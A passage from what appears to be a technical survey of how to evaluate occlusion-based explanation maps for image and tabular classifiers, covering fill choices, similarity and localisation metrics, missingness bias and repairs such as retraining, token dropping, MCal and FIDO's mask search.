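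### Similarity to the original

Two measures compare the filled image with the original directly. MS-SSIM (multi-scale structural similarity), which Wang, Simoncelli and Bovik introduced in 2003, compares brightness (l), contrast (c) and structure (s), meaning whether light and dark fall in the same places:

$$\text{MS-SSIM}(x,\tilde{x}) = l_M^{\,\alpha_M} \prod_{j=1}^{M} c_j^{\,\beta_j}\, s_j^{\,\gamma_j}$$

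The index j runs over M successively coarser versions of the images, and the exponents are fixed weights. Identical images score 1.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) is a distance, despite its name, so identical images score 0. It compares the features that a trained network computes from each image. In the form given by the survey *Optical Flow for Video Super-Resolution* (2022),

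$$D(x,\tilde{x}) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \big\lVert w_l \odot (\hat{F}^{\,l}_{hw} - \hat{F}^{\,l}_{0hw}) \big\rVert_2^2$$

where F̂ and F̂₀ are the two images' features at layer l and position (h, w), H_l and W_l are the layer's height and width, and w_l weights its channels. The paper that introduced LPIPS, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), found that such distances match human judgements of similarity far better than older formulas do. LPIPS comes in several configurations, as *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021) points out, so scores are comparable only within one of them.

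Researchers disagree about whether a higher or lower LPIPS is better. Agarwal and Nguyen prefer a higher score, because a bird photograph without its bird should look different. *IBO* (2024), which covers regions of tissue slides with generated healthy tissue, treats a lower score as better, because the slide keeps its original character. Each reading tests only one of the two demands. Random noise was the most dissimilar of Agarwal and Nguyen's four fills, so a meaningless fill can satisfy their reading. In *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs*, Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2021) instead pair two measures, looking for a low MS-SSIM together with a high true-class probability when random pixels change.

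A better reference image removes the ambiguity. *ControlFill* (2025), a study of object removal, uses pairs of photographs of the same scene with and without an object. A small distance between the fill and the photograph without the object is clearly good. Such pairs are rare, though, and the real background is only one of many plausible fills.

### Comparing the map with a human-drawn box

ImageNet supplies boxes that people drew around objects, and two common measures compare a map with the box B. Chang and colleagues take the pixels with attributions A_u above 0.5 and report the share outside the box,

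$$\frac{\lvert\{u : A_u > 0.5,\; u \notin B\}\rvert}{\lvert\{u : A_u > 0.5\}\rvert}$$

as a rough count of artefacts. A map with one salient pixel, anywhere in the box, scores a perfect 0.

*Localisation error* also takes size into account. It uses the smallest box P that contains every salient pixel and computes the intersection over union,

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\operatorname{area}(P \cap B)}{\operatorname{area}(P \cup B)}$$

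The map fails on an image if the overlap (IoU) is 0.5 or less, and the error is the share of images on which it fails. Because ImageNet objects are often large and central, guessing a box without using any explanation does surprisingly well. If an object fills 60 per cent of the picture, guessing the whole image gives an IoU of 0.6, which passes. On Chang and colleagues' 50,000 photographs, the whole-image guess failed 59.7 per cent of the time, and a centred box covering half the image failed 46.9 per cent of the time. The centred box beat eight of the ten saliency methods they compared. On Agarwal and Nguyen's 2,000 photographs, the whole-image guess failed only about 39 per cent of the time, so a method's error rate has to be compared with the error rates of these guesses on the same images.

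The deeper problem is using the box around the object as the standard. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, describe a classifier that recognises a car by the road beneath it. A map that highlights the road is scored as wrong when it is compared with the box around the car. Chang and colleagues show a milder case, a photograph of a fish in which the map highlights part of the surrounding net. Even when the classifier uses the object, it may need only a fragment, like the seal's whiskers. If that fragment covers a tenth of the box, a map that highlights only the fragment can't have an IoU above 0.1.

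The *pointing game* counts a hit if the map's highest point falls inside the box and a miss if it doesn't, and the score is hits ÷ (hits + misses). This removes the penalty for small regions, but a highest point on the road still counts as a miss. A box is a fair standard only if we have independent reason to think that the classifier uses the object. Otherwise, a low error shows only that the map resembles what a person would have marked.

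### The saliency metric

Dabkowski and Gal proposed a measure that doesn't need a human-drawn box. They crop the photograph to the smallest rectangle containing the salient region, enlarge the crop to full size, and run the classifier on it:

$$s(a,p) = \log\big(\max(a,\,0.05)\big) - \log p$$

where a is the crop's share of the image's area and p the probability of the class given the crop. Lower is better. A crop of a quarter of the image with a probability of 0.8 scores log 0.25 − log 0.8 = −1.39 + 0.22 = −1.16. The floor of 0.05 stops tiny crops from earning extreme scores, and it limits the best possible score to −3.00.

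The metric addresses the preservation question without filling. Dabkowski and Gal crop the image rather than mask it because a mask with fine detail can itself fool a classifier. Popescu and colleagues prefer this metric to localisation error because it counts the road as a good answer if the classifier recognises "car" from the road alone.

The metric has biases. The rectangle stretches across the image if there is one stray salient pixel in a far corner, or two small salient regions on opposite sides. Enlarging the crop distorts its proportions and shows the classifier an unusually close view. The score also depends on the classifier's confidence, so it can't rank maps made for different classifiers. In Chang and colleagues' comparison, the human-drawn boxes averaged 0.392 and the centred half-image box 0.414, which suggests that the metric barely distinguishes knowing where the object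 is from guessing. Popescu and colleagues used it as their main measure but came to doubt whether a good counterfactual explanation should be compact.

### The deletion curve

The *deletion curve* tests the order in which a map ranks the pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues replace pixels from the most to the least important and plot the class probability p(t) against the fraction t replaced. The score is the area under the curve,

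$$\int_0^1 p(t)\,dt$$

and a smaller area is better. If the probability falls steadily from 0.8 to 0 over the first tenth of the pixels, the area is 0.04. If the fall takes half the pixels, the area is 0.20. *Insertion* runs the other way, adding the most important pixels first to an empty or blurred image, and a larger area is better.

If a classifier's probability starts at 0.4, the area under its deletion curve is half that of a curve with the same shape that starts at 0.8. Chang and colleagues therefore use a normalised measure. They divide each fall in log-odds by the fall when every pixel is removed, then count the pixels that must be removed to reach a given percentage of that total fall.

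*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that deletion scores improve as maps become sharper, while insertion scores improve as maps spread out. A method can therefore rank first on one measure and lower on the other without being more or less faithful. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) attributes part of the curve's drop to isolated altered pixels, which push the image off-distribution, rather than to the loss of evidence.

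The results of both curves depend on the fill. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour for deletion, because a good classifier can reconstruct small blurred regions from their surroundings. For insertion, they started from a blurred image, because an oval piece of a photograph on a plain canvas may look like a balloon.

### Stability and computing cost

An explanation that changes with the random seed can't be right every time. To measure *stability*, Agarwal and Nguyen made several maps of each photograph, varying the seed or a setting such as the size of the sliding patch. Five maps give ten pairs, and they compared each pair by SSIM (the single-scale form of MS-SSIM), by the rank correlation of the attributions, and by the correlation of edge directions. Jain and colleagues varied the fill colour instead. Eight colours give 28 pairs, and for each pair they computed the Jaccard similarity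 of the top-ranked patches,

$$J(A,B) = \frac{\lvert A \cap B \rvert}{\lvert A \cup B \rvert}$$

Two lists of 20 patches with 10 in common score 10/30, or 0.33.

High stability is weak evidence in a map's favour, since a method that always highlighted the centre of the picture would be perfectly stable. Replacing the generator is a harder test than changing the seed, because fills from different seeds share the generator's tendencies. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026), which compares how people and vision-language models describe scenes, regenerated all its edited images with an inpainter of a quite different design. The gap it had reported between people and models remained.

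Generative fills also take longer to compute than grey squares, which take almost no time. Agarwal and Nguyen's inpainter needed 0.2 seconds for a 512-pixel-wide image on one graphics processor. At that rate, the 4,356 positions of their sliding patch would take about fourteen and a half minutes per photograph. Chang and colleagues' search for a mask, which also calls an inpainter, took about a minute per image. Dabkowski and Gal trained a separate network on 250,000 images to produce masks directly, and it handled more than a hundred images a second. These timings date from 2017 to 2020 and newer hardware will be faster, so the number of fills and classifier runs per explanation is a better measure than seconds.

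## Simple fills and the bias they cause

Filling with grey, black, blur or random noise takes a line or two of code and needs no knowledge of the data. These fills all leave some trace of what they cover and add something unintended to the input.

### Four ways to cover a bird

Agarwal and Nguyen compared three simple fills with an inpainter on 1,000 bird photographs. Each fill covered the whole outline of the bird. The classifier was Inception-v3, an older convolutional network.

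| Fill over the bird | Photographs still classified correctly | MS-SSIM (similarity to the original) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 92.3% | 1.000 |
| blur | 26.4% | 0.941 |
| grey | 13.3% | 0.731 |
| inpainted | 8.9% | 0.707 |
| noise | 4.4% | 0.692 |

**Grey and black.** Image networks usually start by subtracting the average colour of the training photographs from every pixel. For ImageNet that colour is 0.485 red, 0.456 green and 0.406 blue on a scale from 0 to 1. Setting a pixel to zero after the subtraction makes it grey, and setting it to zero before makes it black, so two papers that report a "zero" fill may have used different colours. Both colours erase the texture of the bird, but if the mask follows the bird's outline, the silhouette remains, and a grey bird shape on a branch is still fair evidence of a bird.

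It is hard to tell how many of the 13.3 per cent the classifier recognised from the silhouette. It also recognised 8.9 per cent of the inpainted photographs, which have no silhouette, perhaps from the habitat. The difference of 4.4 points is a rough guide at best, because flat grey may also have made the classifier mislabel photographs it would otherwise have got right. In their summary, Agarwal and Nguyen describe blurred and greyed-out objects as three times more recognisable than inpainted ones. Their figures support this for blur, but for grey the ratio is only 1.5.

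A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, with weights proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²) at distance d. This test uses σ = 10 pixels, so a neighbour ten pixels away counts 61 per cent as much as the pixel itself. The blur removes edges and fine texture but keeps colour and rough shape. If a classifier recognises lemons by their yellow, blurring a lemon removes almost nothing the classifier uses. Blur is then an *over-regularised fill*, which means it is so close to the original values that features the model uses receive little or no attribution.

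Agarwal and Nguyen also blurred 2,000 photographs completely. The classifier still gave the correct class an average probability of 0.32, compared with 0.001 for a random guess among 1,000 classes. The probability varied widely between photographs, from 0.015 to 0.929 in the nine examples they print. This is a problem for any method that enlarges a blurred region until the classifier no longer predicts the correct class. If the probability is 0.929 with everything blurred, the search may continue until it has covered the whole photograph, and the resulting map highlights everything.

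**Noise.** The program draws each hidden pixel at random. This fill had the lowest recognition rate. The classifier may have failed because the evidence was gone or because the static, which is very unlike anything in the training photographs, pushed it towards some other class. A test that only counts failures can't separate the two, so the low rate doesn't show that noise removes the most evidence. The silhouette is still visible here too, as a bird-shaped patch of static.

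These results date from 2020, and there seems to be no published repeat of the bird test on newer classifiers. The exact percentages would probably be different, but each fill would leave the same traces because they are properties of the images.

### The average patient

In tabular data, the usual simple fill is the column mean. This removes the original value completely, but the mean may not be a typical value, or even a possible one.

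Suppose 90 patients have a blood reading of 1 and 10 have a reading of 41, so the mean is 5. If a decision tree classifies patients with readings above 4 as sick, replacing a hidden reading with the mean counts as evidence of disease, even though 90% of patients have readings below the threshold. Using the median would avoid this problem here, but it would count as evidence of health instead.

Sridhar and colleagues measured such shifts on three medical datasets with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. They filled hidden entries with column means and used the Kullback-Leibler divergence to compare the model's predicted classes before and after. The divergence was between 0.10 and 0.12 on all three datasets, so mean imputation shifted the predictions about as much as blacking out patches of brain scans, for which they found a divergence of 0.12.

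### Regions that already match the fill

Covering a black cat with black pixels changes nothing, so the cat gets no attribution, even from a model that depends entirely on it.

Integrated gradients, a widely used method that doesn't hide regions one at a time, has the same blind spot. It moves the whole input gradually from a baseline b to the actual values x and adds up how strongly the model's output C responds to each feature along the way:

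$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial C\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The feature attributions add up to C(x) − C(b). The factor in front of the integral is zero wherever the input equals the baseline, however large the response.

Black is a particularly bad fill when darkness raises the model's score. Suppose a scan has two pixels, a lesion x₁ and the healthy tissue next to it, x₂, and the model scores disease by how much darker the lesion is, C = x₂ − x₁. A black lesion in mid-grey tissue gives the input (0, 0.6) and a score of 0.6.

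| Baseline | Score of the baseline | Attribution to the lesion | Attribution to the healthy tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | −0.4 |
| Healthy scan (0.6, 0.6) | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

With a black baseline, the healthy tissue gets all the credit and the lesion gets none. A white baseline restores the lesion's credit but also counts the healthy tissue as evidence against disease. Only using the healthy scan as the baseline attributes the whole difference to the diseased area.

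*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argues that in medical images the absence of a feature is often itself a sign of disease. Its example is manometry, which records pressure along the oesophagus during a swallow. The normal wave of contraction appears as high values, and low values in its place are the sign of disease. A collapsed lung can likewise appear on a chest X-ray as a missing lung boundary. A black fill meant to remove the disease from such an image may therefore imitate it.

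They distinguish two senses in which a baseline can lack the evidence. *Basic missingness* requires only that the model give the baseline a score near zero for the disease, and all three baselines in the table meet this requirement. *Semantic missingness* also requires a plausible image that stays close to the original, which only the healthy scan provides. Geiger and colleagues produce such baselines with generative models.

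They tested the simple baselines on three kinds of medical image and measured the share of attribution that fell outside the region marked as diseased (lower is better).

| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| White | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Blur | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Noise | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Best generated healthy version | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

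No simple fill does best on all three. Black does best on brain scans by a wide margin, but blur does best on chest X-rays. The manometry results don't quite fit the argument about darkness, because white should have recovered the credit that black suppressed, but it scored slightly worse. The two-pixel example suggests that this is because a white fill credits the lesion but also gives some credit to everything else that isn't white.

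These shares measure agreement with a marked region, so they have the same weakness as human-drawn boxes. Geiger and colleagues checked this by deleting all attribution outside the marked region and then replacing pixels in the order given by the cleaned map. The classifier's confidence did not fall quickly on any of the three datasets. The experiment could not show whether this was because the classifiers used information outside the marked regions or because the replacement pixels distorted the result.

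### Jigsaw puzzles and mazes

The shapes a fill adds can matter as much as its colour. LIME for images divides a photograph into about 50 irregular pieces, then greys out a random selection of them hundreds of times, recording the classifier's score each time. It then fits an additive model that gives each piece a weight. The method therefore depends on the classifier responding sensibly to photographs with many grey patches.

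Agarwal and Nguyen collected 100,000 of these partly grey images, 500 from each of 200 photographs, and looked at the classifier's top prediction for each. About 20.5 per cent of the predictions fell in three classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-woods, a frilly grey-brown fungus. An even spread over the 1,000 classes would have put 0.3 per cent in any three. When the pieces were inpainted instead, the predictions were spread almost evenly.

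Because grey fills pull the classifier towards these classes, LIME has little variation in the correct class's score to learn from. In one photograph of a kuvasz, a large white dog, the classifier gave the correct breed a probability near zero whichever pieces were grey, and labelled four of the five printed samples "paper towel". The differences between pieces were then mostly noise, and the maps LIME made with five random seeds disagreed. When inpainted content filled the same holes, the probability stayed high unless the dog's eye was missing, and all five maps highlighted the eye.

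A single grey patch does less damage. As one slid across a photograph of a nail, the probability of "nail" began to fall while the patch was still well away from the nail, so the map showed a broad blob around it. The same effect probably explains the averages given at the start (0.09 for grey patches outside the object, 0.04 for inpainted ones).

### Missingness bias

Jain and colleagues studied this drift in 2022 by removing more and more patches from 10,000 ImageNet photographs, each divided into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. To compare a ResNet-50 (26 million parameters) with a vision transformer of similar size (22 million), they painted the patches black for the ResNet and dropped the corresponding tokens for the transformer. They tested three removal orders (random, most salient first, and least salient first) and used the same ranking for both networks.

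With half of the patches black, the ResNet's predictions were concentrated in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while the transformer's stayed about as spread out as before. The ResNet's predictions also changed quickly when the least salient patches were blacked out first, which is hard to explain as a loss of evidence. By the time a quarter of the image was black, its new predictions were mostly unrelated to its original ones.

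Jain and colleagues found much the same drift as with black when they used the average colour, a random colour for each image, or a random colour for each pixel. Blur reduced the bias in the ResNet but did not remove it, and it leaked information, since the researchers could still roughly guess the class of a completely blurred photograph by eye. Three other convolutional architectures, and a ResNet-50 trained to resist deliberately misleading inputs, behaved like the standard ResNet. Very large patches did less harm than small ones, probably because they leave fewer edges for the same area.

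The bias also affects predictions about objects that remain in the image. Another experiment removed the people from 21,634 everyday photographs and checked which other objects the networks still detected. The ResNet's list changed more than the transformer's.

In the comparison of eight fill colours described earlier, LIME's top-ranked patches for the ResNet agreed hardly more between any two colours than random lists would. When Jain and colleagues then blacked out the top-ranked patches, the ResNet's predictions changed about as fast for a random ranking as for LIME's. The black patches were themselves biasing the result, so nobody could have used this check to tell a good map from a random one, and it doesn't prove that LIME's maps were worthless.

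### A brain scan that turns "healthy"

The transformer in those experiments benefited from both its architecture and the option of dropping tokens. It did worse with black patches than with dropped tokens, but still much better than the ResNet. That might suggest that transformers are fairly safe with simple fills.

The brain scan example from the start is a reason not to rely on this. That model was also a vision transformer, and blacking out irrelevant regions changed its prediction from "tumour" to "healthy". It still predicted "tumour" when Sridhar and colleagues kept only part of the relevant area. Across the dataset, masking moved predictions towards "healthy" even when they spared the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be.

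Blacking out an irrelevant patch near the edge of the skull lowers the score for "tumour", so a removal method counts the patch as evidence of a tumour. A doctor who saw this attribution might reasonably suspect that the model had learned to rely on an irrelevant feature, but the attribution may come only from the black squares.

It isn't known why the bias is towards "healthy". Black is an ordinary colour in a brain scan, where it fills the background, so a black patch may look like a place with no tumour. On ImageNet the favoured classes are puzzles and mazes, which look like the mask. A bias towards "healthy" is harder to spot because "healthy" is a plausible label for a brain scan. Sridhar and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how the variety of the data and the type of model together affect the bias.

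### Training on masked inputs

If the problem is that the model never saw black squares in training, one solution is to train it on images that contain them. Jain and colleagues retrained both networks with half of the patches removed at random from each training image. The retrained ResNet kept its original predictions far more often as they removed patches, and LIME's rankings for it became clearly better than random ones. Retraining made little difference to the transformer, as long as they removed patches by dropping tokens.

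Masked training also changes the question that the model's output answers, in a way that connects to the dispute over marginal and conditional fills. Suppose we train a network g to reproduce the output of the original model f when some features are hidden, and we penalise the squared error. Many complete inputs share the same kept values x_S, and g has to give one answer for all of them. The answer with the smallest average squared error is the mean:

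$$g^*(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

When a feature is hidden, the answer with the lowest average squared error is the conditional average. In the earlier two-feature example, f = x₁ and the features agree 90 per cent of the time. If x₁ is hidden and x₂ = 1, then f returns 1 in nine cases out of ten and 0 in the tenth. The average squared error of an answer a is 0.9(1 − a)² + 0.1a², which is lowest at a = 0.9, the value that a conditional fill gives. Covert and colleagues point out in their survey that a model trained with features missing therefore approximates conditional replacement without the need to generate replacement values.

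The approximation holds only if the choice of what to hide does not depend on the content. Otherwise, the mask itself gives the network information about what is hidden. The network must also be able to distinguish a hidden patch from a real one. A black patch in a photograph of the night sky could be either, so the network can only average over both possibilities.

The training target also matters. Jain and colleagues trained on the ImageNet labels, so their retrained networks learned to predict the label from the visible patches. Their predictions equal the original model's conditional average only if the original model's predictions were right. A network retrained on labels may not repeat the original model's characteristic mistakes, which are often what the explanation was meant to reveal.

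Retraining is also the repair that takes the most computation. The ResNet-50 took about 20 hours on four graphics processors in 2022, which is manageable, but retraining is impossible when a model is available only through a company's interface.

### Dropping patches from a transformer

Dropping tokens leaves the weights alone. Each attention layer updates a patch by taking a weighted average over the patches in play. Leaving out a scaling constant, the result for patch i is

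$$o_i = \frac{\sum_{j\in S} e^{\,q_i\cdot k_j}\, v_j}{\sum_{j\in S} e^{\,q_i\cdot k_j}}$$

where q, k and v are lists of numbers that the network computes from each token, and S is the set of patches that remain. A black patch stays in both sums and contributes the v of a black patch. A dropped patch leaves both sums, and the weights of the others grow so that they still add up to 1. The remaining tokens keep their position codes, so the network doesn't treat the survivors as neighbours.

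The method can only remove whole tokens. If the region to be removed cuts through a patch, Jain and colleagues drop the entire patch, which removes slightly too much. The method also can't be used with techniques that search for a mask by gradually fading pixels in and out, because a token can't be partly removed.

A transformer trained on 196 patches is not guaranteed to work well with 98. The evidence that it does comes mostly from ImageNet, and the medical results are much less encouraging. Sridhar and colleagues followed the earlier work and made their transformer's attention layers ignore hidden patches. The bias fell only from 0.170 to 0.150 on chest X-rays, and it rose from 0.118 to 0.140 on brain scans.

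### Correcting the outputs

MCal, which Sridhar and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, leaves the model as it is and adjusts its outputs afterwards. If z is the list of logits for the m classes, the corrected logits are

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

where W is an m × m table of weights and b is a list of m constants. To find them, one collects pairs of a clean input x and a masked version x′ and minimises

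$$\mathcal{L}(W,b) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{CrossEntropy}\big(R(f(x')),\ \mathrm{Class}(f(x))\big)\Big]$$

Class(f(x)) is the model's top predicted class for the clean input, so the procedure needs no true labels. It rewards corrections that bring the prediction for the masked input back to that class.

Suppose masking always lowers the logit for "tumour" by 1.5 and raises the one for "healthy" by 1.5. A scan with clean logits (2, 0) then gets (0.5, 1.5), and the prediction changes to "healthy". Adding b = (1.5, −1.5) restores the original logits. But if masking gave every scan the logits (0, 2), no choice of W and b could separate the tumours from the healthy scans. The correction works only if masking shifts or stretches the logits without erasing the difference between the two kinds of scan.

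Fitting W and b is easy because the loss is convex, so any local minimum is a global one. For a target class c, the cross-entropy is −R_c + log Σₖ exp(R_k). This is convex in R because the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex and −R_c is linear. R is computed from W and b using only addition and multiplication by fixed numbers, so the cross-entropy is also convex in W and b. Averaging convex functions gives another convex function, so the average loss is convex too.

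Sridhar and colleagues claim slightly more than this allows when they say that training always reaches the same solution. Adding one constant to every entry of b leaves the probabilities unchanged, so many solutions give the same loss. If the training examples can be separated perfectly, the loss keeps shrinking as the weights grow, and there is no best solution. The guarantee also applies to the cross-entropy, not the measure of bias, which they don't optimise directly because it depends only on the top class and so has no useful gradient.

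In practice they fit a separate correction for each level of masking, since the bias grows as more of the input is hidden. The table gives the bias, measured as the Kullback-Leibler divergence and averaged over those levels, so lower is better. "Built-in support" means ignoring hidden patches in the transformer's attention, or using XGBoost's own handling of missing entries.

| Dataset | No repair | Built-in support | Retraining | MCal |
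|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 0.118 | 0.140 | 0.0007 | 0.0074 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.150 | 0.0267 | 0.0088 |
| Breast tissue slides | 0.187 | 0.154 | 0.0219 | 0.0043 |
| PhysioNet patient records | 0.117 | 0.081 | 0.0056 | 0.0050 |
| Breast cancer measurements | 0.102 | 0.213 | 0.0057 | 0.00002 |
| Fetal heart recordings | 0.106 | 0.285 | 0.0066 | 0.0034 |

MCal has the lowest bias in five of the six rows, and it also came first on two sets of medical exam questions given to a language model. Retraining left about a tenth as much bias as MCal on brain scans and almost the same amount on the patient records.

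The comparison somewhat favours MCal because it uses a separate correction for each level of masking, while the retrained model uses one set of weights for all levels, learned with half of the features hidden. Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that a single correction for all levels usually does worse than retraining. In longer training runs on the tabular data, retraining sometimes overtook MCal. Still, a correction is worth trying first because it takes a few seconds to fit.

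XGBoost's built-in support for missing values doubled the bias on the breast cancer measurements and nearly tripled it on the heart recordings. XGBoost sends a missing entry down a default branch at each split, and it learns which branch to use from gaps in the training data. The bias probably grew because these datasets had few gaps or none, which left little or no basis for choosing the default.

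In the paper's tabular tests, one repair replaces hidden entries with column means, and the paper describes the unrepaired case the same way. The two score 0.144 and 0.102 on the breast cancer data, so the description must leave out some difference between them.

Low bias doesn't automatically mean a better explanation. If LIME or a Shapley method works on the logits and uses one correction throughout, the effect on its attributions φ follows from simple algebra:

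$$\phi_k^{\text{corrected}} = \sum_j W_{kj}\,\phi_j$$

The constants in b drop out of the map because they are the same for every masked input. The corrected map for "tumour" is a weighted mixture of the original maps for all the classes, so if W changes nothing, the map stays the same, even if b has corrected many predictions. The correction can do more if the method works on probabilities or if each level of masking has its own correction. On the brain scans, Sridhar and colleagues found that, after correction, the features LIME and SHAP ranked highest came closer to sustaining the prediction on their own. In their printed examples, LIME also tended to give less weight to patches at the border. Both results are good signs, although the first was measured on the corrected model.

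The correction can overfit when there are many classes, because the number of parameters it has to fit grows from 20 for four classes to about a million for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. In such cases, Sridhar and colleagues suggest penalising large weights or allowing only one weight per class.

### Whether the repaired model is still the same model

One objection to each of these repairs, as to retraining, is that the explanation describes a different model from the one in use. Jain and colleagues consider this a more pressing drawback of retraining than the computation it requires.

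Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. In the earlier example, the models f = x₁ and g = x₂ always agree because the two features are always equal. Someone who retrains to explain f could end up with g, which makes the same predictions on real data, and the explanation would then identify the wrong input. This objection is decisive for a programmer who wants to find the column that the model uses.

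The objection matters much less to someone asking how much information each feature supplies. Conditional attributions are the same for f and g, so a stand-in that matches the original model's outputs on real data is good enough, provided it was trained to predict those outputs and not the true label. The match is easy to check on complete inputs, and anyone who explains a retrained model ought to report it.

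The objection applies less to dropping tokens, which keeps the original weights and gives exactly the original predictions when no tokens are dropped. It changes only how the model runs on partial images, where the original model has no better-founded behaviour to preserve.

MCal falls between the two. The network is frozen, and its accuracy on complete inputs stayed about the same in the tests, but on masked inputs the correction is meant to override what the model does. Sridhar and colleagues call the bias a superficial artefact because a simple adjustment of the outputs removes so much of it, but they acknowledge that it may be less superficial in other kinds of model.

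That description fits only if the black squares are confined to the explanation method and nothing similar appears in the images the model receives in use. Hospital scans can have cropped edges or black bars over a patient's name, and a model that classifies a scan as healthy because of a black bar will do so in the clinic too. Anyone checking for that failure needs to test the unrepaired model, because the repair is designed to hide the failure on masked scans.

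## Filling the gap with a generative model

A generative fill makes the input look more natural and leaves the model unchanged, whereas the repairs for missingness bias change the model or correct its outputs to handle artificial-looking inputs. The aim is usually to approximate the conditional average. Researchers have built such fills into several attribution methods, with gains ranging from large to barely measurable.

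### Averaging over plausible patches

The precursor of these methods is the version of *prediction difference analysis* that Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, developed for images. It hides one square patch w at a time, draws S plausible replacements for it, and averages the classifier's probabilities for class c:

$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus w}) \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p\big(c \mid x_{\setminus w},\, x_w^{(s)}\big)$$

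Here x∖w is the image without the patch and x_w⁽ˢ⁾ is the s-th replacement. The patch's attribution is its *weight of evidence*,

$$\mathrm{WE}_w = \log_2 \mathrm{odds}\big(p(c\mid x)\big) - \log_2 \mathrm{odds}\big(p(c\mid x_{\setminus w})\big)$$

where odds(p) = p/(1 − p). If the probability is 0.8 with the patch and averages 0.5 without it, the odds fall from 4 to 1 and the patch gets 2. A negative value means that the patch counted against the class. Because the patches overlap, each pixel's final attribution is the average over all the patches that contain it.

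In the standard set-up, the hidden patch is 10 pixels wide and sits inside a 14-pixel square, so the program predicts the replacements only from a frame two pixels thick. Zintgraf and colleagues justify this by noting that a pixel depends most strongly on its near neighbours, and that this dependence is the same across the image. They draw the replacements from a multivariate normal distribution, which captures only the average pixel values and how the values vary together. The replacements can therefore continue a colour or a gradient into the patch, but they can't form a detailed feature such as an eye.

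Even this crude conditional fill changed the maps. Zintgraf and colleagues compared it with a marginal fill, which copied patches from the same position in other photographs. The marginal maps gave a lot of credit to pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours, for example on a saxophone, while the conditional maps concentrated more on the object. With a conditional fill, a patch gets credit only if it matters to the class and can't be predicted from its surroundings. They compared the maps only by eye, on a small set of images.

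The method is slow. A 10×10-pixel window moved one pixel at a time across a 224×224-pixel image has 46,225 positions, and trying ten replacements at each takes 462,250 classifier runs. In 2017, explaining one image took 20 to 70 minutes on a graphics processor, depending on the classifier.

Hiding one patch at a time also misses redundant evidence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, notes that sliding-patch occlusion computes only one of the many comparisons that make up a Shapley value, the one in which everything else is still present. Prediction difference analysis makes the same comparison with a better fill. If either of an animal's eyes is enough for the classifier, replacing them one at a time changes little, so both eyes get almost no credit. A method that replaces separate regions together can avoid this.

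### How FIDO searches for a region

Chang and colleagues built such a method and named it FIDO, for "Fill-In the DropOut". (Dropout means switching off inputs at random.) An image 224 pixels wide has 50,176 pixels and therefore 2 to the power 50,176 possible masks, far too many to try. FIDO instead learns a probability θ_u of keeping each pixel u, starting from 0.5 everywhere. Each round of the search has five steps:

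1. Draw a batch of masks. In each mask, z_u is 1 (kept) with probability θ_u and 0 (removed) otherwise, independently for every pixel.
2. Give the generator the kept pixels of each masked image and take a fill x̂ from it.
3. Combine the kept pixels and the fill into a complete image x̃.
4. Run the classifier on x̃ and compute the log-odds of the class, s(x̃).
5. Compute the loss and adjust θ to reduce it.

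The loss depends on the question. For deletion, it is the score plus a charge λ for each removed pixel. For preservation, it is the negative of the score plus the same charge for each kept pixel:

$$L_{\text{deletion}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\theta}\Big[\,s(\tilde{x}) + \lambda\sum_u (1-z_u)\Big]$$

$$L_{\text{preservation}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\theta}\Big[-s(\tilde{x}) + \lambda\sum_u z_u\Big]$$

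The paper prints the two penalties the other way round. That fits a mask where 1 marks a removed pixel, but the paper defines 0 as removed. With the losses as written here, important pixels get a high θ in the preservation search and a low θ in the deletion search.

The penalty λ sets how much each pixel in the region must change the log-odds to justify its inclusion. Most of the experiments used λ = 0.001. In the preservation loss, keeping 5,000 pixels (about a tenth of the image) then adds 5 to the loss, so it helps only if it raises the log-odds by more than 5. A rise of 5 would take a probability of 0.5 to 0.993. A larger λ gives a smaller region, and Chang and colleagues found that every method they tried produced artefacts when λ was low, so a map from this kind of search should be reported with its λ.

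Step 5 needs a gradient, which tells the program how the loss would respond to a small change in each θ_u. A binary draw doesn't provide one. The computer draws a random number r between 0 and 1 and keeps the pixel if r > 1 − θ_u, which happens with probability θ_u, so a tiny change in θ_u nearly always leaves the mask exactly as it was. FIDO gets round this with the *Concrete distribution*, a smooth stand-in for the binary draw:

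$$\tilde{z}_u = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\left[\log\frac{\theta_u}{1-\theta_u} + \log\frac{r}{1-r}\right]\right), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The temperature τ controls how close the result is to 0 or 1. With θ_u = 0.5 and r = 0.6, a temperature of 1 gives 0.60, while FIDO's temperature of 0.1 gives 0.98. The second value is almost binary but still changes smoothly with θ_u. The gradients are slightly biased because they are computed from the soft masks rather than the binary ones.

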